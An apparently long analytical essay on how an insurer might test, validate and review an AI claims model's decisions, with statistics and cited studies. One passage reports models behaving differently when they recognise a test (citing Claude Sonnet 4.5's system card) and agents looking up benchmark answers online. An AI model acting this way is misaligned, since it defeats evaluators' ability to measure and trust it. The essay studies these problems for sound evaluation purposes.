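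Hugging Face cites an agent that succeeded on 60% of customer-service tasks in a single run but on only 25% in all of eight runs. If every task had been equally hard and every attempt independent, the second figure would have been below 2%, so the agent must have been fairly dependable on some tasks and very poor at others. This inconsistency matters to an insurer that wants to treat like cases alike, even if the average error rate is acceptable, because two claimants with the same claim may get different answers. Many testers cannot afford to repeat tests on this scale. Hugging Face estimates that eight runs of everything Kapoor and colleagues tested would cost about $320,000.

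The insurer should run a simpler alternative through the same cases, because a score means little without a comparison. According to Hugging Face, Kapoor and colleagues found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in one customer-service benchmark. If 95% of the insurer's claims are valid, a rule that accepts every claim decides 95% of them correctly. The simpler system may even be better value. On a benchmark of web tasks, one agent scored 40% for $1,577, while another scored 42% for $171.

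Comparing two systems takes fewer expert answers than measuring either one. If both reach the same decision on a claim, they are both right or both wrong, so that claim cannot affect the difference between their error rates. The experts need to check only the claims on which the systems disagree. If the systems disagreed on 6% of the 1,500 claims, the experts would have to check 90, at a cost of $3,600.

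### Showing that failures are rare

A 2% error rate is easy to observe, since the model will make about 30 errors in 1,500 cases. Rare failures are harder. Suppose the insurer wants to know how often the model pays a claim on a policy that has already lapsed, and finds no such payment in *n* cases. If the true rate of these failures is *p*, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

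(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At $40 a case, the insurer would pay the following amounts.

| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed, all free of the failure | Cost | Failures a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | $12,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | $120,000 | 100 |
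| 0.01% | 30,000 | $1,200,000 | 10 |

Each tenfold increase in safety costs ten times as much to demonstrate. The last test would cost more than the $1,000,000 the insurer would lose in a year if it didn't check the model at all.

These figures assume that the model passes, but a good model often would not. If its true failure rate were 0.05%, half the limit in the second row, it would have only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 cases without a failure. After one failure, the upper limit rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and the insurer needs roughly 4,700 cases in total to reach the same conclusion. To have a good chance of passing the first time, a model needs a true failure rate well below the limit being tested.

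The cases must also be independent. Lijo had an AI model draft 140 financial briefs, found no errors in them, and put the upper limit on its error rate at 2.1%. Lijo calls this limit generous to the model, because the 140 briefs came from only 20 sets of company filings. Similarly, 3,000 claims from a single storm would be much weaker evidence than 3,000 claims spread over a year.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered software such as aircraft controls, which may have to fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. They also examined running several independently written versions of a program, so that one could cover for another. This helps only to the extent that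 the versions fail independently, and confirming that at such low failure rates would take just as much testing.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made a similar calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars had a death rate no higher than this, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. With a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, this would take about twelve and a half years.

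The insurer has an advantage over a car company because it already has 100,000 claims a year on file and can run the model through all of them for $50,000 without risking any harm. It doesn't have the right answers for those claims, so it has to check the model's decisions, but it can save money where a cheap and reliable check exists. Using a database to see whether a policy had lapsed costs almost nothing, so the insurer could look for that failure in every claim. For failures that only an experienced assessor would recognise, it has to pay the $40.

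The insurer can also concentrate its testing on cases where it expects the model to fail, such as claims with contradictory documents or forged receipts. This is often the quickest way to find faults, which the supplier can then correct. But it does not measure the failure rate in ordinary use, because the insurer deliberately chose difficult cases.

### What more cases cannot fix

The margin of error accounts only for chance in which cases are sampled. It shrinks as the sample grows even if the test measures the wrong thing, so a very large test can give a precise but misleading answer.

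Test cases may differ from real ones. In an earlier example, an update to the insurer's app made the model wrongly decide an extra one in twenty claims. Even a test on 150,000 claims from before the update would not have revealed this fault. As a precaution, the insurer can have the model decide incoming claims alongside the handlers for a few weeks, with only the handlers' decisions taking effect. This tests the model on current claims in their real form, but it postpones the saving from delegation, which is $900,000 a year, or $75,000 a month. The delay can easily cost more than the test cases.

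The model may also change after the test. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced the model behind an unchanged name without telling users. An insurer's contract can require the provider to give notice of such changes. The insurer can also rerun the model on its old cases every month for $750, since it has already paid for the answers. A sudden change in the results would show that something had happened, but unchanged results would not show that the model handles new kinds of claim.

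Mistakes in the answers do more damage than one might expect. Let *k* be the share of the answers that are wrong. If the decisions are simply to pay or refuse, and the model's errors are independent of those in the answers, the measured error rate will be

*e*(1 − *k*) + (1 − *e*)*k*.

With a true error rate of 2%, and the handlers' old decisions as the answers, so that *k* is 1.5%, this comes to 3.4%. The insurer would conclude that the model was barely cheaper than the handlers, who become the better choice at 3.8%. But if the supplier trained the model on the handlers' decisions, the model may have learned some of their mistakes, and the test will count those as correct. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) reports a case of both effects, in which one wrong reference answer made two correct models look wrong and a third, which shared the error, look perfect. AI models can help find such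 answers cheaply. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) puts the cost of an automated audit of a 500-task benchmark at $200 to $400, less than a dollar a task. Experts would then need to re-examine only the answers the audit flagged.

A model can also do well on a test because it has seen the answers. Kapoor and colleagues used an AI model to read the records of their agents' runs and found that some agents had searched the web for the benchmark and looked up the solution. They also had to discard one agent's results because they discovered, only after paying for the runs, that test data had leaked into the agent. The usual defence is to keep some tasks hidden from developers, but Hugging Face cites an earlier review that found no such tasks in seven of 17 agent benchmarks. The insurer's own claims are safer than a public benchmark if it doesn't give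 the test cases to the supplier. If it reports each failure for the supplier to correct, those cases become training material, and the insurer needs new ones for the next test.

Finally, some models behave differently when they recognise a test. In the system card reporting its safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), Anthropic wrote that the model had sometimes told testers it thought they were testing it. When researchers suppressed internal activity associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests. Good behaviour in an obvious test is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Cotra (2026) raises a related difficulty in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. AI companies publish their models' scores on alignment benchmarks, which are meant to measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but it is hard to tell whether training has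 only taught the models to score well on them without behaving as intended.

Adding cases does not help if the model can detect that it is being tested, because a model that detects one artificial case will probably detect a thousand. A simple scoring model cannot detect a test, but an agent that reads the files might, especially if the files are invented and look tidier than real ones. The insurer can reduce this risk by testing the agent on real files, delivered in the same way as live claims.

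### When to stop testing

A test is worth buying only if its result could change what the insurer does. Its value is the expected cost of the best choice now, minus the expected cost of the best choice after seeing the result. Decision theorists call this the value of information.

Take the choice between the model and the human handlers. The handlers cost $1,950,000 a year in all, including their mistakes. Suppose that, before any testing, the insurer thinks there is a 90% chance that the model's error rate is 2% and a 10% chance that it is 6%. At 2% the model costs $1,050,000 a year, and at 6% it costs $3,050,000. The expected cost of using it untested is therefore

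0.9 × $1,050,000 + 0.1 × $3,050,000 = $1,250,000.

This is much less than the handlers cost, so with no further information the insurer should use the model. A perfect test would let it go back to the handlers in the one case in ten where the model is bad, and would reduce the expected cost to

0.9 × $1,050,000 + 0.1 × $1,950,000 = $1,140,000.

Even a perfect test is worth only $110,000 in the first year, so the insurer should not pay more than that for any real test.

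A fairly small test provides most of this value. Testing 400 cases would cost $16,000, and the insurer would expect about 8 errors from the good model and 24 from the bad one. If it rejected the model at 17 errors or more, it would seldom choose wrongly, and the test would be worth about $100,000. Extending the test to 1,500 cases would measure the error rate more precisely, but it would cost another $44,000 and add no more than about $10,000 in value for this decision.

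The test's value depends on what the insurer believed beforehand and how long the choice would bind it. If the insurer had been sure that the error rate was between 1% and 3%, testing would have been worth nothing for this choice, because the model outperforms the handlers anywhere in that range. The test would be worth about five times as much if the choice were binding for five years, and less if the insurer could easily switch back to the handlers after a month, because a bad model would not stay in use for long.

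A test may also inform other decisions, which adds to its value. The insurer might find that the model handles burst pipes well and subsidence badly, and keep the subsidence claims for its staff. It might use the result to negotiate a lower price. The measured error rate will also help it decide which claims to review, and a difference of one percentage point could matter a good deal for that decision even if it doesn't affect the choice between the model and the handlers.

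Lijo's experiment shows how much the stakes affect the number of test cases needed. Checking a brief was worth the effort only if the drafting model's error rate was above 4.5%, so about 67 briefs without an error would have been enough to justify not checking. In another of Lijo's examples, the threshold is 0.85% and 352 error-free cases would be enough. Neither calculation addresses whether the model is safe in general, and testing for that could continue indefinitely.

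The insurer can apply the same reasoning to each batch of tests. Before paying $4,000, plus the cost of the delay, for another hundred cases, it should ask which results would change its plans, how likely they are, and how much the change would save. If no plausible result would change its plans, it should stop testing. If its remaining worry is a fault that might appear after the next update, testing on more old claims will not help, and the money would be better spent checking a sample of the model's decisions once it is in use.

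## Deciding which decisions to review

Validation gives the insurer a rough estimate of how often the model is wrong, but it does not stop a wrong decision from taking effect. To prevent that, someone has to review the decision beforehand, and the insurer must choose which of its 100,000 claims a year are worth reviewing.

### The break-even error rate

Let *r* be the cost of one review. If the model's decision is right, the insurer gets nothing for its money. If the decision is wrong, which happens with probability *e*, the reviewer finds and corrects it with probability *c* and saves the insurer *L*. A review is therefore worth its cost when

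*e* × *c* × *L* > *r*.

Dividing both sides by *cL* gives the break-even error rate, *r*/(*cL*). In our example a review costs $8 and catches 80% of wrong decisions, so the break-even rate is

$8 / (0.8 × $500) = 2%.

This is also the model's average error rate. Reviewing every claim would cost $800,000 and stop 1,600 of the year's 2,000 wrong decisions. The other 400 would cost $200,000, bringing the total to $1,000,000, which is what the insurer loses if it reviews nothing. Reviewing a random half of the claims would result in the same total.

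Even a careful validation test may not show whether reviewing every decision is cheaper than reviewing none. The $60,000 test described earlier put the error rate between about 1.3% and 2.7%. Reviewing everything costs $280,000 a year more than reviewing nothing at the lower rate, and $280,000 less at the higher rate.

The statistician W. Edwards Deming gave factories a similar rule for the parts they buy. If inspecting a part costs *k*₁ and repairing a finished product that contains a bad part costs *k*₂, the factory should inspect every part when the share of bad parts exceeds *k*₁/*k*₂, and none otherwise. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* calls this the all-or-none rule and lists its assumptions. One is that the factory tests every finished product, so a bad part costs it a repair but never reaches a customer, whereas an insurer has no such final test.

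The all-or-none result follows from using a single error rate. If every claim is equally likely to be wrong, each further review adds the same cost and saves the same amount, so the total cost rises or falls at a constant rate and is lowest when either no claims or all claims are reviewed. Deming's rule also requires a stable process, because an average defect rate from good weeks is a poor guide to a batch made on a faulty machine.

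Meteorologists use the same reasoning to decide when a forecast justifies taking precautions. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies their cost-loss model to AI answers. If an answer has a 30% chance of being faulty, review is worthwhile when it costs 20% of the loss a faulty answer would cause, but not when it costs 40%. The model assumes that review prevents the whole loss. If that were true for the insurer, its break-even rate would be 1.6%.

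Real reviewers miss errors, and they also make new ones. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a condition that allows for both. Let *u* be the chance that a decision is wrong after review, for whatever reason. Accepting the decision unseen costs *eL* on average and reviewing it costs *r* + *uL*, so review is better when

*e* > *u* + *r*/*L*.

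(Lonkar writes this in terms of the chance that the decision is right.) If reviewers only ever remove errors, *u* is *e*(1 − *c*), and the condition becomes the one above. For the insurer, *u* is 0.4% and *r*/*L* is 1.6%, so the break-even rate is again 2%. If reviewers also spoil one right decision in every 200, the break-even rate rises to 2.6%, and reviewing every claim loses money. Lonkar recommends that firms keep count of the correct outputs their reviewers change, but the paper is theoretical and does not measure how often this happens.

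### Sorting claims by risk

The insurer can do much better than either extreme if it can tell which decisions are more likely to be wrong. Suppose a risk score flags 20,000 claims on which the model's error rate is 7%, leaving 80,000 on which it is 0.75%. The total is still 2,000 errors, but 1,400 of them are in the flagged fifth of the claims.

| Illustrative yearly figures | Cost of reviews | Escaped errors | Loss from them | Total |
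|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | $0 | 2,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Review the 20,000 riskiest claims | $160,000 | 880 | $440,000 | $600,000 |
| Review everything | $800,000 | 400 | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |

An $8 review saves an average of $28 in the risky group and $3 in the other group. Reviewing the 80,000 claims in that second group would cost $640,000 and save $240,000. The score is therefore worth up to $400,000 a year to the insurer, far more than a slightly cheaper reviewer could save.

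Of the 880 errors that escape, 600 come from claims that nobody reviewed. Preventing one of these would have cost about $1,333 in reviews and saved $500, though each will seem avoidable to whoever investigates it later.

A fixed target for escaped errors can cause the same waste. If the insurer's board wanted no more than 500 escaped errors a year, staff would have to review about 63,000 more low-risk claims, spending $507,000 to save $190,000. The board might have good reasons for this, such as harm to claimants that *L* leaves out, but it should know that the extra reviews would cost $317,000 more than they save.

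Claims differ in how much an error would cost as well as in how likely one is. In an earlier example, 100 of the year's wrong decisions cost $6,200 each and the rest cost $200 each. Reviewing a claim pays if the chance of an error is above 0.16% when the error would cost $6,200, and above 5% when it would cost $200. The cost can also depend on the direction of the mistake. If a wrongful refusal costs $1,000 and a wrongful payment $250, review breaks even at a 1% chance of error for refusals and 4% for payments. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows formally that no single threshold on the probability of error can be right when the two kinds of mistake have different costs.

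The paper also covers the case where reviewers can check only a given number of cases. The cheapest policy is to rank cases by expected saving, *ecL* − *r* in our notation, and work down the list until the reviewers run out or the saving falls to zero. Since the cases with the largest expected savings come first, each further review is expected to save no more than the one before. Jensen and Meckling assumed that monitoring has diminishing returns, and this ranking is one reason it would.

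The calculation changes if reviewers decide each claim afresh and their decision replaces the model's. Review then improves accuracy only if the reviewers are right more often than the model *on the claims they review*. The insurer's handlers get 1.5% of claims wrong. If that rate applied to the 80,000 low-risk claims, where the model gets only 0.75% wrong, errors would rise from 600 to 1,200, and the insurer would also have to pay for the reviews. The handlers would probably do better than their average on easy claims, but the insurer should check this.

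The cost of a review may also rise above $8. *Queue & AI* (2026) models an office where people review AI drafts alongside other work. Time spent on one draft delays everything behind it, so the risk at which a review becomes worthwhile rises as the office gets busier. It falls when a missed error costs more or reviewers are more effective. If a storm filled the insurer's queue and each review caused $4 worth of delay elsewhere, the break-even rate would rise from 2% to 3%. An insurer that keeps a threshold set in a quiet month will therefore review too much in a busy one. Lowering the threshold also adds reviews, which lengthens the queue and raises the cost of the next review.

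Because reviewers are scarce, Lonkar sets a strict limit on the share of cases a firm can send for review or the number of hours it can spend reviewing them. If no threshold satisfies both this limit and the firm's limits on critical errors, the system does not qualify for automatic processing. Lonkar also says the firm must not relax the threshold after seeing the errors in its final test.

### How good a guide is the model's own confidence?

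One obvious source of a risk score is the model's own stated confidence in each answer. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja measured how much reviewing this saves. The study covered six kinds of document work from financial services, including copying fields from fund documents, screening names against a list and reconciling accounts. Ahuja tested four AI models, each in three setups. In the plain setup, the prompt contained only the task. The "governed" setup also required a source passage and a stated confidence for every answer, with an instruction to decline where the document did not support one. The "verified" setup added a second pass in which the model checked its own output. Ahuja ran each of the 72 combinations of task, model and setup three times, producing 5,093 scored answers.

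Ahuja judged each configuration by two standards. To clear the demonstration bar, it had to get everything right in one run on one case, which is about what a management committee sees when a supplier comes to present. The production bar had four requirements:

- at least 99% of answers correct across all cases and runs;
- the same output each time for the same input;
- at least 95% of cited passages actually present in the source;
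- a stated confidence that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

Of the 72 configurations, 57 cleared the demonstration bar and 32 cleared the production bar. Among the 25 that cleared only the demonstration bar, 22 fell short on accuracy, 15 on confidence, eight on consistency and six on citations. Three of the 25 failed only on consistency, which a single demonstration can't reveal.

Averages also hid large differences between tasks. All the models copied fields without error, but their combined accuracy on reconciliation was only about 80%. One model scored 93% overall but 32% on reconciliation. Its answers on whether an account balanced were about as accurate as guessing, and its answers on the amount of the discrepancy were much worse.

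To measure the review burden, Ahuja assumed that a reviewer checks the least confident answers first and stops once no more than 1% of all answers are still wrong. Ahuja set the cut-off on half of the cases and tested it on the other half, much as a firm would have to set it on past cases and apply it to new ones.

| Setup | Share a person must review | Configurations that stayed within 1% errors | Average response time |
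|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 seconds |
| Governed | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
| Verified | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

If confidence is the only guide to which decisions to review, the plain setup needs full review because it gives the reviewer nothing to sort by. But an insurer also knows the size and type of each claim, so it could use those to sort even a plain model's output.

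Asking for citations and confidence did not make the models more accurate (they got 96% of answers right in the plain setup and 95% in the other two), but it let reviewers skip half of the output. Adding the self-check let them skip a further five percentage points but doubled the response time. Ahuja writes that only this last setup broke the error limit, but the counts of 17 and 16 out of 20 are too close to distinguish the setups. With hindsight, a reviewer of the self-check setup needed to check at least 47% of the answers. The cut-off sent only 44% for review, which suggests that it sent too few.

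A lot of work remains even after halving it, because the stated confidence was not very informative. Ahuja measures the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a useless signal scores 50%. The averages were 63% and 65%, below the production bar of 70%. For summaries of real company filings, the score was 52%.

The insurer's invented risk score would get about 76% on the same measure. If it got 64% and still flagged 20,000 claims, it would capture about 950 errors instead of 1,400, and the insurer's total would be about $780,000 instead of $600,000. At 52%, reviewing the flagged claims would save only about $31,000 a year. A fairly weak score is therefore worth having, but the insurer has to measure it on its own claims before relying on it. Ahuja's figures are a rough guide at best, because four of the six tasks used artificial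 documents that were cleaner than real ones, and the two bars are one practitioner's view of what a regulated firm needs.

### Errors the score does not see

A risk score can only direct reviewers to the kinds of error it can detect. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of payments under the main American food-benefit programme, divides errors into those an AI system could detect and those it could not. In its standard case, the AI flags 80% of the detectable errors and human reviewers correct 80% of the real errors among the flagged cases, so only 64% of the detectable errors get fixed. Flagging every detectable error would not help correct the undetectable ones.

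The simulation compares reviewing only the cases that the AI flags with a combined approach, in which staff also do ordinary reviews of unflagged cases. When the AI flagged only 60% of detectable errors, 17 jurisdictions met the target by reviewing only flagged cases and 25 met it with the combined approach. When reviewers corrected only 60% of the flagged errors, the numbers were 17 and 24. Under the combined approach, an ordinary review may still catch an error that the AI misses, but not one that the AI flags and the reviewer passes, because flagged cases do not go through ordinary review afterwards.

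The danger for the insurer is a new fault among claims with low scores. If the app update that causes an error in one extra claim in twenty affected this group, the group's error rate would jump from 0.75% to nearly 6%, three times the break-even rate, and no reviewer would be checking those claims. The 0.75% was measured in the past, so the insurer has to keep sampling low-score claims to know whether it still holds.

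### Two readers or one: breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence that sorting by risk can work comes from medicine. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, although very few women screened have cancer. A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women compared this practice with one in which software scored each examination from 1 to 10 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). Examinations that scored 10, about 7% of the total, still had two readers, and nearly all the others had one.

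The radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the comparison group. They found more cancers in the AI group (338 against 262) and recalled almost the same number of healthy women (772 against 765).

The number of cancers found at screening can overstate a method's benefit, for instance if the extra cancers would never have caused trouble. A stronger test is the number of women diagnosed after a clear result, before their next screening or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 of these later-diagnosed cancers per 1,000 women with AI-supported screening and 1.76 with ordinary double reading. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did (the upper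 limit was 18%). AI-supported screening caught 80.5% of cancers and double reading caught 73.8%, and both correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer.

Removing the second reader from most examinations can't by itself have led to more cancers being found. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images with higher scores, and radiologists could see the scores while they read. Hernström and colleagues intended this, hoping readers would look harder where cancer was more likely. The trial therefore supports using these features together, but it can't show how much of the benefit came from the way second readers were assigned.

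The trial also doesn't support leaving low-risk cases unread, since at least one radiologist looked at every examination. The insurer's plan for its 80,000 low-risk claims goes beyond what the trial tested. The researchers also didn't choose the cut-off by comparing the cost of a reading with the cost of a missed cancer. The software was already calibrated to put about a tenth of examinations at each score, and a cost-effectiveness analysis was still under way in 2025.

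In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, a study of past examinations, 80% of 1,254 cancers had the top score of 10, compared with about 9% of the examinations without cancer, so such a score can help in choosing which examinations to review. But the share was 93% for cancers that radiologists had found at screening and only 40% for those that appeared later, some of which may not have been visible at screening. Still, a second reader is useful only for cancers that the first would miss, and the score was much worse at picking out that group.

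The insurer's risk score could have the same weakness if reviewers struggle to tell who is right on the claims it flags. They may then catch fewer than 80% of the errors in risky claims. Even then, at the example's 7% error rate, an $8 review pays for itself as long as reviewers catch only 23% of the errors or more.

### How long to check

So far the insurer could buy only one kind of review, which costs $8 and catches 80% of errors. In practice a reviewer can glance at a claim or spend an hour on it. Lijo uses the theory of search that B. O. Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s to study how long a person should spend checking a piece of AI work.

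Suppose the work contains an error with probability *e*, and that finding an error takes κ minutes on average when there is one. If the search is equally likely to succeed in any minute, the chance of finding the error within *V* minutes is

1 − exp(−*V*/κ).

Repairing an error takes *R* minutes. One that escapes costs *L* minutes of somebody's time later on. (Lijo writes *c* for this cost, which here stands for the catch rate.) After *V* minutes without success, an undiscovered error remains with probability *e* × exp(−*V*/κ). One more minute would find it with probability 1/κ and save *L* − *R*. The checker should therefore carry on for as long as

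*e* × exp(−*V*/κ) × (*L* − *R*)/κ > 1,

which means stopping when the chance of a remaining error has fallen to

*e*† = κ/(*L* − *R*).

Solving for *V* gives the best checking time, κ × ln(*e*/*e*†). If *e* is below *e*† to begin with, the best time is zero.

In Lijo's example, checking for an error takes five minutes on average, repairing one takes ten minutes, and an undetected error wastes ten hours. That makes *e*† about 0.85%.

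| Error rate of the AI's work | Best checking time | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% |

Replacing a model that errs 10% of the time with one that errs 1% of the time saves eleven and a half minutes of checking, but, surprisingly, just as many errors get through (last column). The error rate does not appear in the formula for *e*†, so a sensible checker with a better model reaches the same acceptable level of risk sooner and stops there. Further improvements reduce the number of errors that get through only once the model is good enough to use unchecked.

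An insurer that wants fewer errors to escape review may therefore do better to make checking easier than to buy a more accurate model. If displaying the relevant policy clause next to each decision halved the time needed to find an error, *e*† would also halve.

The all-or-none result need not hold if the insurer's reviews follow Lijo's search curve, so that $8 buys an 80% catch rate and smaller sums buy less. Ignoring the cost of repairs, some checking is then worth its cost wherever the error rate is above about 1%. Without a risk score, the best policy would be to spend about $3.50 on every claim and catch half of the errors, for a total of about $845,000 a year. That is less than the total for giving every claim the $8 review or reviewing none, but much more than the $600,000 achieved with the risk score. With the score, the best amount to spend on each risky claim would be about $9.70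 instead of $8, but this would save only about $7,000 more, so the standard review is close to the best one.

### The price of trusting too much

Lijo's checker has to know the error rate. Someone who believes that it is *m* times lower than it really is will stop too early, and *m* times as many errors will escape. Counting both the checking time saved and the later cost of the errors, the net loss on each piece of work is

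κ × (*m* − 1 − ln *m*).

With κ at five minutes, a person who thinks the AI ten times as reliable as it is saves about 12 minutes on each piece of work and causes about 46 minutes of trouble later, a net loss of 33.5 minutes. Believing that the AI is ten times *less* reliable than it is wastes only seven minutes. The asymmetry arises because excessive checking costs a little more time for each increase in suspicion, whereas escaped errors multiply. (The formula requires that both the well-informed and the trusting person do some checking. If trust leads someone to skip checking altogether, the loss is smaller than the formula gives, though still a loss.)

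A manager who measures only speed will see the reviewer who trusts the algorithm as more productive. That reviewer has no reason to disagree, because the consequences of a missed error usually fall on someone else, often in another department. An insurer that pays reviewers by the number of claims they clear encourages them to trust the algorithm too much.

Some of these results are sturdier than others. Over-trust makes work faster and no better, and usually worse, whatever the shape of the search curve. The constant escape rate depends on several assumptions:

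- *The search has no end.* If a reviewer can work through a short list of items and be sure of finding any error, a full check leaves no errors to escape.
- *Success is equally likely in any minute.* When Lijo tried curves on which errors become easier or harder to find as time passes, the escape rate no longer stayed constant.
- *The reviewer sets a time and keeps to it.* If the reviewer stops at the first error instead, escapes in Lijo's example are 0.60% for a model that errs 30% of the time and 0.84% for one that errs 2% of the time, so the better model lets slightly more through.
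- *Each piece of work has at most one error that matters, and repairs are always sound.*

The reviewer must also adjust checking time smoothly to the risk, but in Lijo's test an AI reviewer mostly checked everything or nothing. For the insurer, the first assumption, a constant escape rate, is the most doubtful. It is more likely to hold for fraud checks, which could go on indefinitely, than for verifying that a policy was in force, which is a short task with a definite end.

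### When unreviewed errors spread

All of these rules treat each decision separately. But an unreviewed mistake can lead to others, as when an AI agent files a wrong note and then relies on it for the next case. Darapaneni and colleagues add this to the calculation. Let *a* be the share of actions that an agent takes without review and *h* the expected harm from one such action when nothing spreads. They suppose that the harm grows with the share that goes unreviewed, at a rate β, so that the average cost of an action is

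*r*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + β*a*).

The first part is the cost of reviews and the second is the harm. If β is zero, the total is a straight line in *a*, and the answer is again to review everything or nothing. If β is positive, the harm rises faster and faster as *a* grows, and the lowest cost can lie in between, at

*a** = (*r* − *h*)/(2β*h*).

If this is more than 1, the agent should act without review. If *h* is greater than *r*, a person should review everything.

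Darapaneni and colleagues give three examples with β at 1.5. When the harm is 0.8 of the cost of a review, the best unreviewed share is 0.08, so people should check nearly everything. When the harm exceeds the cost of a review, the share is zero. For an agent whose harm is a third of the review cost, they give a share of 0.78, but that is the result for a ratio of 0.3. For a third, the formula gives 0.67, so a person should review one action in three, not the "about a fifth" they suggest. The best share is evidently sensitive to small changes in these numbers, and they point out that nobody has measured them.

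Reviewing one of the insurer's low-risk claims costs $8 and prevents $3 of harm on average, but under the formula it can still be worth reviewing some of them. If β is 1.5, it is best to leave 56% unreviewed, so staff should review the other 44%, or about 35,000 claims. They should still review none if β is below about 0.83.

The formula assumes that each additional review slightly reduces how far errors spread, which is plausible when an agent builds on its own earlier work. But the insurer's claims mostly do not depend on one another, and its errors repeat because they share a cause, such as a faulty update. Staff should not need 35,000 reviews a year to notice such a cause and have it corrected.

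## Choosing who checks: people or other software

The insurer's budget assumes that reviewers catch 80% of the wrong decisions they look at. Organisations usually know what a review costs, because it appears on the payroll, but they rarely measure how often a review works. If the insurer's reviewers really catch 40%, the break-even error rate doubles from 2% to

$8 / (0.4 × $500) = 4%.

Reviewing the 20,000 riskiest claims still costs $160,000, but it now stops only 560 of their 1,400 errors. The other 840 escape, as do the 600 errors in unreviewed claims. That makes 1,440 missed errors and raises the yearly total from $600,000 to $880,000. Each increase of ten percentage points in the catch rate saves $70,000 a year.

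The insurer could easily overlook this. Its records would show 560 corrections instead of 1,120, and a manager might well take the lower number as a sign that the model had improved.

### How many errors people catch

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people check the work of an AI agent that browses the web. They ran three studies, each with twelve employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants gave the agent tasks and judged the results. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and the agent's answer was wrong in ten of the twelve completed attempts. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them found the right answer.

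In the next study, participants judged finished answers with the help of one of three summaries of the agent's work.

| Summary | Wrong answers spotted | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links to the evidence | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

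Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. The participants' comments suggest another reason the flowchart did worst. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's steps looked reasonable. An insurer that shows reviewers the model's reasoning to help them find mistakes may therefore reassure them instead.

For the last study, the researchers built a new interface around the list of requirements and compared it with the agent's ordinary display. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the new interface and 73% with the old one. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with either interface, and that the whole improvement came from rejecting two fewer right answers. Participants spotted errors faster with the new interface (in 230 seconds instead of 271), but when they accepted a wrong answer, they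 were also more confident in it (4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6).

A catch rate of 54% would put the insurer's break-even error rate at about 3%. The insurer shouldn't simply adopt this catch rate, because an experienced claims assessor may do better than an office worker checking unfamiliar web searches. But the assessor's task is harder in one respect. Only 7% of the insurer's flagged claims are wrong, compared with half of the answers in the last study, and people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. Psychologists call this tendency the low-prevalence effect, and Lijo says his own experiment on checking could not test it.

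People can also do worse with AI than without it. Lijo re-examines an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a business problem chosen to be just beyond GPT-4's abilities. Consultants working alone got it right 84.5% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those who had GPT-4 and 60% for those who also had an introduction to prompting. Both groups with GPT-4 finished sooner. Lijo points out that it is impossible to tell from the published data whether the consultants using GPT-4 trusted it too much or decided that more checking wasn't worth the effort.

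The result was better in a study of court work. A court may give a default judgment when a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, but someone has to check that the claim meets the legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an AI assistant was more accurate than unassisted people on every requirement. People who used it followed some wrong recommendations on points that unassisted reviewers got right, but they caught most of its mistakes, and on balance its advice helped them.

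These results probably differ because of how good the AI was at the task. Deferring to it helped where it was better than the person and did harm where it was worse. Before an insurer gives reviewers an AI assistant, it should therefore compare the assistant with its reviewers on the claims they will see, which are the ones that are hardest for the claims model.

### When reviewers run out of time

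A review also catches less if the reviewer has to hurry. Some of the best evidence comes from the American patent office, where an examiner must grant a patent unless they can state a reason for refusing it. A claims reviewer is in much the same position, because the model's decision stands unless the reviewer finds something wrong with it.

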